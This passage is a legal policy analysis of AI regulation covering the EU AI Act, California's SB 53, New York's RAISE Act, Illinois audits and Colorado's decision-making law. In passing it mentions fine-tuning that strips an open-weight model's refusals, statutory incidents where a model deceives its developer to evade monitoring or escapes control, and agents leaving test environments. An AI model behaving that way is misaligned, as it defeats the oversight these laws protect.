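Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. An employer must tell its workers before using such a system on them. If the deployer has reason to think even correct use could be dangerous, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the national authority. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately.

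A bank that complies with financial rules on internal governance counts as meeting the Act's general monitoring duty, so it does not need to keep two sets of procedures.

### A hospital that turns a chatbot into a triage tool

Suppose a hospital licenses a general chatbot to draft letters to patients. The hospital is a deployer, and because drafting letters is not a high-risk use, it has very few duties beyond helping its staff learn about AI. Its emergency department later writes new instructions for the chatbot so that it reads nurses' notes and ranks waiting patients by urgency. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

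Like the bank that used a chatbot to rank job applicants, the hospital has changed the system's purpose and so becomes its provider under Article 25. It would owe the duties in Article 16 as well as those in Article 26, even though it has not changed the chatbot's code. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system also becomes its provider.

The chatbot's developer stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the hospital. Under the 2026 amendment, this means providing, where relevant, technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer has good reason to put such a clause in its standard terms. The hospital would then have to choose another supplier, negotiate a special contract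 or take on the provider's duties without that help. The developer would still have to provide the basic information about its model required by Article 53.

The hospital might instead fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on 250,000 old patient notes. A separate rule determines whether it would then also become the provider of the underlying model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies a model as a new model provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

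A common way to estimate training operations is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. The hospital's notes might contain 100 million tokens, so training on them would take 4.2 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

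Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines provide fallback thresholds for companies that cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 operations. Even a company above the threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so it does not have to document training done by someone else.

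This is a sensible result for hospitals, since few of them could run the tests that Article 55 requires, but it is weaker as a protection against extreme risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can stop an open-weight model from refusing dangerous requests, and this normally takes far less than a third of the original compute. If a model took 10^26 operations to train, another company could use 3 × 10^25 to alter it without reaching the one-third threshold, although that is three times the amount that would bring a new model under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission could still act in such cases, because the compute figure is only an indication and the underlying question is how much the model has changed. But a company that relies on the figure would not expect to have any duties.

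If the triage tool later began to rank women with chest pain too low, the hospital would have to stop using it, correct it and notify the national authority. If somebody used the same model to plan an attack on a water supply, the hospital would not be involved. The model's provider would have had a duty to anticipate that danger, but only if the model was capable enough to count as a systemic risk. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so it would count only if its capabilities were high enough despite the lower compute, or if the Commission designated it.

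### Enforcement by the AI Office and national authorities

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the duties of model providers. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety, supervise most AI systems. In the triage case, the authority in the hospital's country would deal with the tool, and the AI Office would deal with the model it is built on. If the hospital believes the model's provider withheld information, it can complain to the AI Office, since companies that build on a model have a legal right to do so.

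The 2026 amendment made the AI Office responsible for more systems. The Office now has sole responsibility for a system built on a general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, if the same company or another company in its group developed both. It is also responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Parliament and Council justify this by the reach of such services and their potential to cause large and complex harms to society.

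National authorities still supervise AI in products such as medical devices, AI used in critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. They also supervise deployers outside the developer's group. If an agent made by a model developer caused an accident at an electricity company, the AI Office would examine the model, while the national authority would normally examine the control system and how the company used it. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this kind of division to slow intervention when AI agents go wrong. The amendment requires authorities to cooperate, but the AI Office has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up a case about one of its systems. That is very slow if the agent is still running, though reasonable for a dispute about paperwork.

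The AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the provider to correct problems. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that has broken the rules intentionally or negligently, or that refuses access or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, since 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

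The amendment also gave the AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of European competition regulators. The Office's officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can make a company's promises legally binding. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies, which is about €2.7 million a day for the developer with €20 billion in annual turnover.

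Articles 91 to 93, which govern investigations of models, contain no such right of entry. The AI Office can therefore enter a developer's European office to investigate its chatbot, but must rely on documents and access to the model when it suspects a breach of the model duties. Some of the developer's most useful evidence may also be in California or Hangzhou, outside the reach of an EU inspection.

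How well the AI Office can use these powers depends on its staff. The amendment requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. The Office started early, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq. Some requests went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published full summaries of their training data.

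### Model duties before use duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. The amendment, which came into force on 27 July, postponed both dates, officially because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were behind schedule. The model duties were not postponed. They depended less on those standards and authorities, because the Code of Practice was already available and the AI Office was already operating.

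| Duties | Who owes them | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Model duties, for models released since 2 August 2025 | Model providers | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Model duties, for models released earlier | Model providers | 2 August 2027 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and emergency triage | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

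For developers, the EU can enforce its rules on extreme risk before its rules on everyday uses. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer for failing to assess systemic risks, but no authority can fine a software firm for failing to assess the risks of its hiring tool until December 2027 at the earliest. Some rules on uses are already in force, however, including the Act's bans and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

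Providers of older models have longer to comply, until August 2027. Orrick notes that later fine-tuning by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life, so a developer could probably keep improving a model from early 2025 under the later deadline. The extra time matters little for the most capable models, which developers replace quickly, but it matters more for older open-weight models that remain in circulation.

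A bigger difficulty is that some extreme risks arise from how AI is used. An AI system that helps control the electricity or water supply is high-risk under the AI Act, but the duties to test it, oversee it and watch for failures do not begin until December 2027. Until then, the grid operator who can install a manual override has none of these duties under the Act, although other infrastructure laws still apply.

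The delay may also last longer than the table shows. A high-risk system that is on the market before the start date does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, a company that sells a single unit before that date can keep selling identical copies afterwards. A triage tool that a private hospital starts using in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

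Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment gave Brussels more time but made mostly cosmetic changes. The amendment did simplify some paperwork, especially for smaller companies, but the main requirements in Article 16 will be much the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. Whether companies find them easier to meet by then depends largely on whether the standards are ready.

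The delay also weakens the duties on model developers. A developer that has signed the Code must report a serious disruption of infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. Article 26 would have required the infrastructure company to tell its system's provider immediately, and the provider could then have passed the information on to the developer. Until December 2027, whether the company tells the provider depends on contracts, other laws or goodwill.

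## California, New York and Illinois: duties on frontier developers alone

Three US states have passed laws on catastrophic risk, and all three bind only the companies that train the largest models. The laws place no duties on businesses that use such a model, sell a product built on it or rent out the computers it runs on. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. California's legislature had earlier passed a broader bill, which the governor vetoed.

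### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 1047 (2024) would have bound developers, operators of large computing clusters, and auditors. Its main duties concerned models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a developer would have needed a governance programme before starting training, and a way to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A cluster operator would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut that customer off. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresented the findings would have faced a fine.

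Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a small, specialised model might do as much harm as a large, expensive one, so a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored the setting in which people use a model. It would have applied strict standards to a large model that only sorted customers' emails, but none to a smaller model that helped to run a power station.

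That reasoning seems to favour duties on power stations and hospitals. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, again applies to developers based on training compute and leaves out the cluster operators and auditors.

The change came from an expert working group that advised the governor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases its principles on "trust but verify". It strongly emphasizes transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. About a month after the report's release, Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, amended SB 53 along the same lines.

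A law that mainly requires disclosure has good reason to start with developers, because they hold most of the information. Such a law also does less damage if it covers the wrong model. SB 1047 could have kept a harmless large model off the market, whereas SB 53 would require some paperwork from its developer. The legislature postponed the problem of small models. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it accepts that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Nothing in SB 53 reflects Newsom's point about the setting in which a model is used.

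### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold.

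A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The statute also gives duties to smaller frontier developers, although the bill's official title mentions only "large developers" and some summaries describe it that way.

| Every frontier developer must | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk |
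| Report critical safety incidents | Write, publish and follow a safety framework |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Avoid misleading statements about whether it follows its framework |
| Let safety staff report dangers without punishment | Give those staff an anonymous way to report inside the company |
| | Send the state summaries of risks from its internal use of models |

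The revenue test exempts some well-funded companies. A start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing could train one of the world's most capable models, and California would not require it to have a safety framework. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in one year does not count as a large developer until the following January.

Once a company exceeds both thresholds, many of its duties under SB 53 concern its conduct as a whole. The law is therefore close to the compromise between regulating models and regulating companies.

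### The definition of catastrophic risk

All these duties depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
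- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An ordinary malfunction can kill many people without meeting this definition. Suppose a hospital group uses a frontier model to set drug doses, and a recurring error kills 60 patients. Nobody made a weapon, an unintended error is not murder, and the model never evaded anyone's control. A court might also treat the deaths as 60 incidents rather than one.

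The clause on cyberattacks is narrow too. A criminal who directs a model through each step of an attack provides human oversight, so the attack would probably fall outside the definition unless the model also evaded control. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice have to assess offensive hacking whether or not a person directs it, as well as harmful manipulation, which does not appear in SB 53.

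The statute excludes losses in the value of shares, so if a fake video about a failing bank caused share prices to fall by $50 billion, none of that would count towards the $1 billion. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. Under this last exclusion, a developer is not responsible for a model that provides textbook chemistry, but there may be disputes about a model that collects scattered public facts into a usable plan.

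### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside evaluators, protection against theft, responses to incidents and the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

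Under SB 53, the company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. The law sets no minimum standard and imposes no general duty to withhold a dangerous model, but a company that promises in its framework to withhold one must keep that promise.

If a company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could assist with biological weapons, the company breaks the law by releasing a model without that test. But if it first changes the framework to make the test optional, the release does not break the promise. The company must still publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public would at least know that it had lowered its standards, and rivals, customers and legislators could react.

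Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than a contact address, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may black out trade secrets and details whose release could harm security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

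Large developers must also assess models they use only internally and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This covers some of the dangers that arise before a model has any customers. The public cannot read the summaries. An earlier version of the bill included public disclosure, but a later California Assembly analysis lists the removal of that provision among the amendments.

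### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
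- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

In California, deception is the only incident a developer must report before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model, its developer would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report the theft. This limit matters for the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026. It also reduces what the state can learn, since officials in most industries get much of what they know about rare disasters from near misses.

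Employees may notice dangers that never become reportable incidents. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The employee can report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. These protections apply even if the dangerous model is below the compute threshold, provided the employer is a frontier developer.

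An employee who suffers retaliation, such as dismissal, can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such role may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it.

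### Penalties and enforcement in California

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, misleading the public, missing an incident report or not following its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. The penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers must publish and report but face no fines under it if they don't.

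The fines are so low that companies probably have more to fear from bad publicity, or from someone citing a proven violation in a private lawsuit over a later accident. SB 53 itself gives members of the public no right to sue.

The American Bazaar reported in 2026 that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI programme. It also covered xAI's lawsuit against a separate California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law violated its free-speech rights and would expose trade secrets, but a judge refused to halt it while the case continued. A developer could make a similar free-speech argument against SB 53, though a complaint about trade secrets would be weaker because SB 53 allows companies to remove them.

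Outsiders will struggle to judge how well officials enforce the law, because incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised totals.

### Businesses that use a model without training it

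Even if the bank in the hiring example had revenue of $40 billion and sent thousands of CVs a day to a frontier model through an online interface, it would have no duties under SB 53, because it did not train the model. Its revenue would matter only if it were a frontier developer. In the statute, "deploy" means making a model available to someone else, so the developer, not the bank, deploys the model.

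Fine-tuning would not normally change this. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The hospital that fine-tuned an open-weight model on its old patient notes used about 4 × 10^19, less than a millionth of that. The software firm and the app store are outside the law for the same reason. So is a cloud provider, unless it trains frontier models itself.

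This makes sense for a bank that ranks CVs. The grid operator is a harder case, because SB 53 does not require it to keep a manual override or take any other precaution. It also does not have to tell the model's developer or the state if the agent goes wrong. It may file an incident report as a member of the public, but the Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to review such reports. The office must review reports from developers.

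### New York's amended RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York was already working on a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) describes the act's ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the ban in SB 1047.

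Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that she had threatened to veto the Act or replace its whole text with California's. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

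The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the ban. It copies California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties, but gives developers much less time to report an incident. They must do so within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. It also uses California's definition of an incident, so developers still don't have to report a stolen model until it leads to death or injury.

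New York also creates an office to administer its law. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and it can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies its owners and contacts and paying a share of the office's costs. The Act gives the office no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement resembles a licence only in part. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

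The Act leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. If a grid operator had disabled its manual override before an AI agent caused a blackout, the developer could raise this in its defence. But the Act does not require the operator to keep an override, so the developer would have to rely on another law or a contract to make the operator share the cost.

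### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois adopted the outside audit requirement that California had dropped. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires them from 2028.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary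 and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their procedures work as intended. But the auditor only has to judge whether the company complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. If a framework requires testers to ask a model 20 questions about nerve agents, an auditor can check that they asked all 20 and recorded the answers honestly, but does not have to decide whether 20 questions were enough.

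The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep its client. The Act allows the developer to redact the audit report even when state officials ask to see it, which makes it harder for the officials to spot a lenient audit.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
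| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

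A developer that works in all three states can probably use much the same framework and transparency reports in each, and will need to plan for the 72-hour deadline. Federal efforts to override state AI laws could displace all of these rules.

### "Trust but verify" and its critics

The most detailed defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may lock poor rules into law, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. It relies on developers, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

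The argument has become more urgent since SB 53 passed. Singer and colleagues point out that models have since found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in software and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They consider the law insufficient and want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

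After finishing their work on the report, several contributors moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report's general support for the approach therefore probably deserves less weight than its admissions of what is missing.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives California no systematic way to check compliance, and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough."

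The text of SB 53 largely supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries written by the developers, and the Act gives it no power to enter their premises or test their models. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can evaluate models itself. Illinois's auditors will be able to compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which is an improvement. However, none of the three states has given its officials an express power to test whether a model is safe.

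Koonin objects to frontier regulation in general, arguing that the structure of global AI development weakens the usual tools of regulation. A state would find it hard to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no business in the United States, even if people in California downloaded its model. The objection is stronger against a limit on what developers may build than against SB 53, since a duty to publish a safety framework does little to slow an American company. But California will collect evidence mostly from companies within its reach, and may learn little about the models of those outside it.

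By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, including the compute threshold. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Those criteria favour a simple measure such as training compute, even though it would not cover a small but dangerous model, as Newsom warned in 2024.

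## Colorado, Texas and the EU's bans: rules attached to uses

A law about how people use AI applies to models of any size, so it doesn't exempt dangerous models for being small. Colorado places duties on businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people. The EU and Texas ban certain uses, although most of the Texas bans apply only if a company intended the harm.

### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

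In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that never took effect. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, it would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have had a similar duty. A bank using a hiring tool would also have needed a risk-management programme, a yearly review and an impact assessment, which is a written account of what the tool is for, how it might discriminate and what the bank is doing about it. In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the law firm Proskauer called such requirements onerous for employers.

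According to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the act only after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it, and two years of wrangling followed. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that designing a model is protected speech and that the act would force it to rebuild its product around Colorado's views on fairness. Two weeks later, the US Department of Justice moved to join the case. The department had never before joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The court suspended enforcement on 27 April, and Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

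Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessment. It also drops a safe harbour for companies that followed NIST's framework or the ISO standard, so those guides lose the legal weight they would have had in Colorado. The law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, healthcare or essential government services.

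Suppose the hiring tool ranks a Colorado applicant 180th out of 200 and the bank rejects her. The bank must already have told applicants that it uses such a tool, though a prominent link on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also tell her how to find out who made the tool and what kinds of personal data it used. She can have factual errors corrected, but not the score. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That person must have the authority to reverse it, must look at primary evidence such as her CV, and may not simply defer to the ranking. The software firm must give the bank instructions, a description of the tool's known limitations and notice of important updates.

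The bank must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could matter a great deal if 50,000 people apply. Colorado's rules list factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the harm to the consumer, the cost of a review and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must give specific evidence to justify it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

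These rights help an applicant contest a decision, but they do little to reveal a pattern across decisions. If the tool marks down people who write in a second language, each of them receives a separate letter, and nobody has to compare the letters. An impact assessment under the 2024 act might have caught the problem before the bank rejected anyone. But a company can treat an assessment as a formality, while a rejected applicant has a strong personal reason to pursue her case.

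Colorado's law also has large exemptions. It exempts most healthcare providers except when they act as employers. The emergency department that turned a chatbot into a triage tool would owe extensive duties in the EU, but in Colorado it would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

Victims can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and the court must now divide fault between the developer and the deployer. If the rejected applicant won $100,000 and the court found the software firm 70% at fault, the firm would owe $70,000 and the bank $30,000.

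The National Law Review describes this liability as several rather than joint, so each company pays only its own share. The statute is less definite, since it creates no new joint liability but keeps any that existing law permits. If the software firm went bankrupt, the applicant might recover only $30,000. The developer is liable only if the bank used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

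The companies cannot escape this division by contract. The law voids any clause that would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own discrimination, so the software firm cannot sell its tool on condition that the bank pays for any bias the firm built into it. This addresses the practice Gardhouse and colleagues described, in which software providers push risk onto their customers. An exception protects a developer that supplied the required documents and whose customer used the tool for something it was never meant to do. Both companies can still buy insurance. The rule covers only discrimination, so an electricity company could still agree to pay for a blackout caused by its supplier's AI agent.

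The law leaves out most general-purpose chatbots. It excludes technology that communicates with consumers to inform them, make recommendations or generate content, if nobody has contracted, marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and if an acceptable-use policy forbids using its output for them.

A developer can meet the second condition with a sentence in its terms of use. If the bank ignores that sentence and instructs the chatbot to rank applicants, the bank has configured it for a consequential decision. The exclusion would then probably no longer apply, and the bank would have to give applicants the usual notices and reviews. The developer would still have very few duties, because they extend only to uses it marketed, configured or contracted for.

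That seems fair when a customer breaks the terms without the developer's knowledge. But the law does not require the developer to check whether customers follow the terms. It also exempts companies that make a component, such as a model, if they do not actually know that someone has built it into a decision tool. A developer therefore has some reason not to find out. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness where a developer's terms forbid high-risk uses.

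### Colorado's final rules and xAI's lawsuit

The number of decisions the law covers depends heavily on what "materially influence" means. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law proposed to presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if the tool scored or ranked a person, the decision-maker saw the result, and the decision matched it. A company could rebut the presumption, but might need to keep evidence that its staff used independent judgment, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

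Businesses objected to this presumption and to the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind future decisions. The point has some force because Attorney General Phil Weiser's term ends in January 2027.

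The department adopted the final rules on 19 November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI then had 28 days, until 17 December, to ask the court to block the new law. The attorney general may not enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on such a request. The original order, described in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), also protects companies from later penalties for violations up to that day. If the same protection carries over, a long court case would protect companies from penalties for violations throughout that period.

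xAI had made no publicly reported request by early December, and it would have a weaker case than before, since the legislature has removed the anti-discrimination duties at the centre of its lawsuit. Even if the law survives, enforcement may be light. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the financial year, on the assumption that the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

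### The EU's Article 5 bans

Under Colorado's law, a company can use AI for any of these decisions as long as it follows the procedure. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act removes that choice for some uses. Since February 2025, it has banned:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect
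- scoring people on their social behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly as a result
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
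- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as an imminent terrorist threat.

Most of these bans protect people's rights rather than their lives. Many are aimed at employers, police forces and software companies, which operate openly enough for a ban to work. The ban on manipulation comes closest to addressing extreme risk, since the Code of Practice also covers manipulation. The ban can apply to a system that distorts behaviour even if that was not its objective.

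The EU added two more bans in 2026 after a scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok. AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode' lawsuit against Elon Musk's businesses* reports that Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025. By January, people were using them to make realistic sexual images of real women, and researchers warned that some images appeared to show children. The Commission's plan for amending the AI Act did not address such images, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but the Council and Parliament each added a ban. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports that a coalition of 57 members of Parliament had pressed for one.

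One new ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

Under the European Union's amending regulation, a provider breaks these bans if it sells a system intended for making this material, such as a "nudifier" app that undresses people in photographs. A provider also breaks them if it sells a system made for other purposes, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

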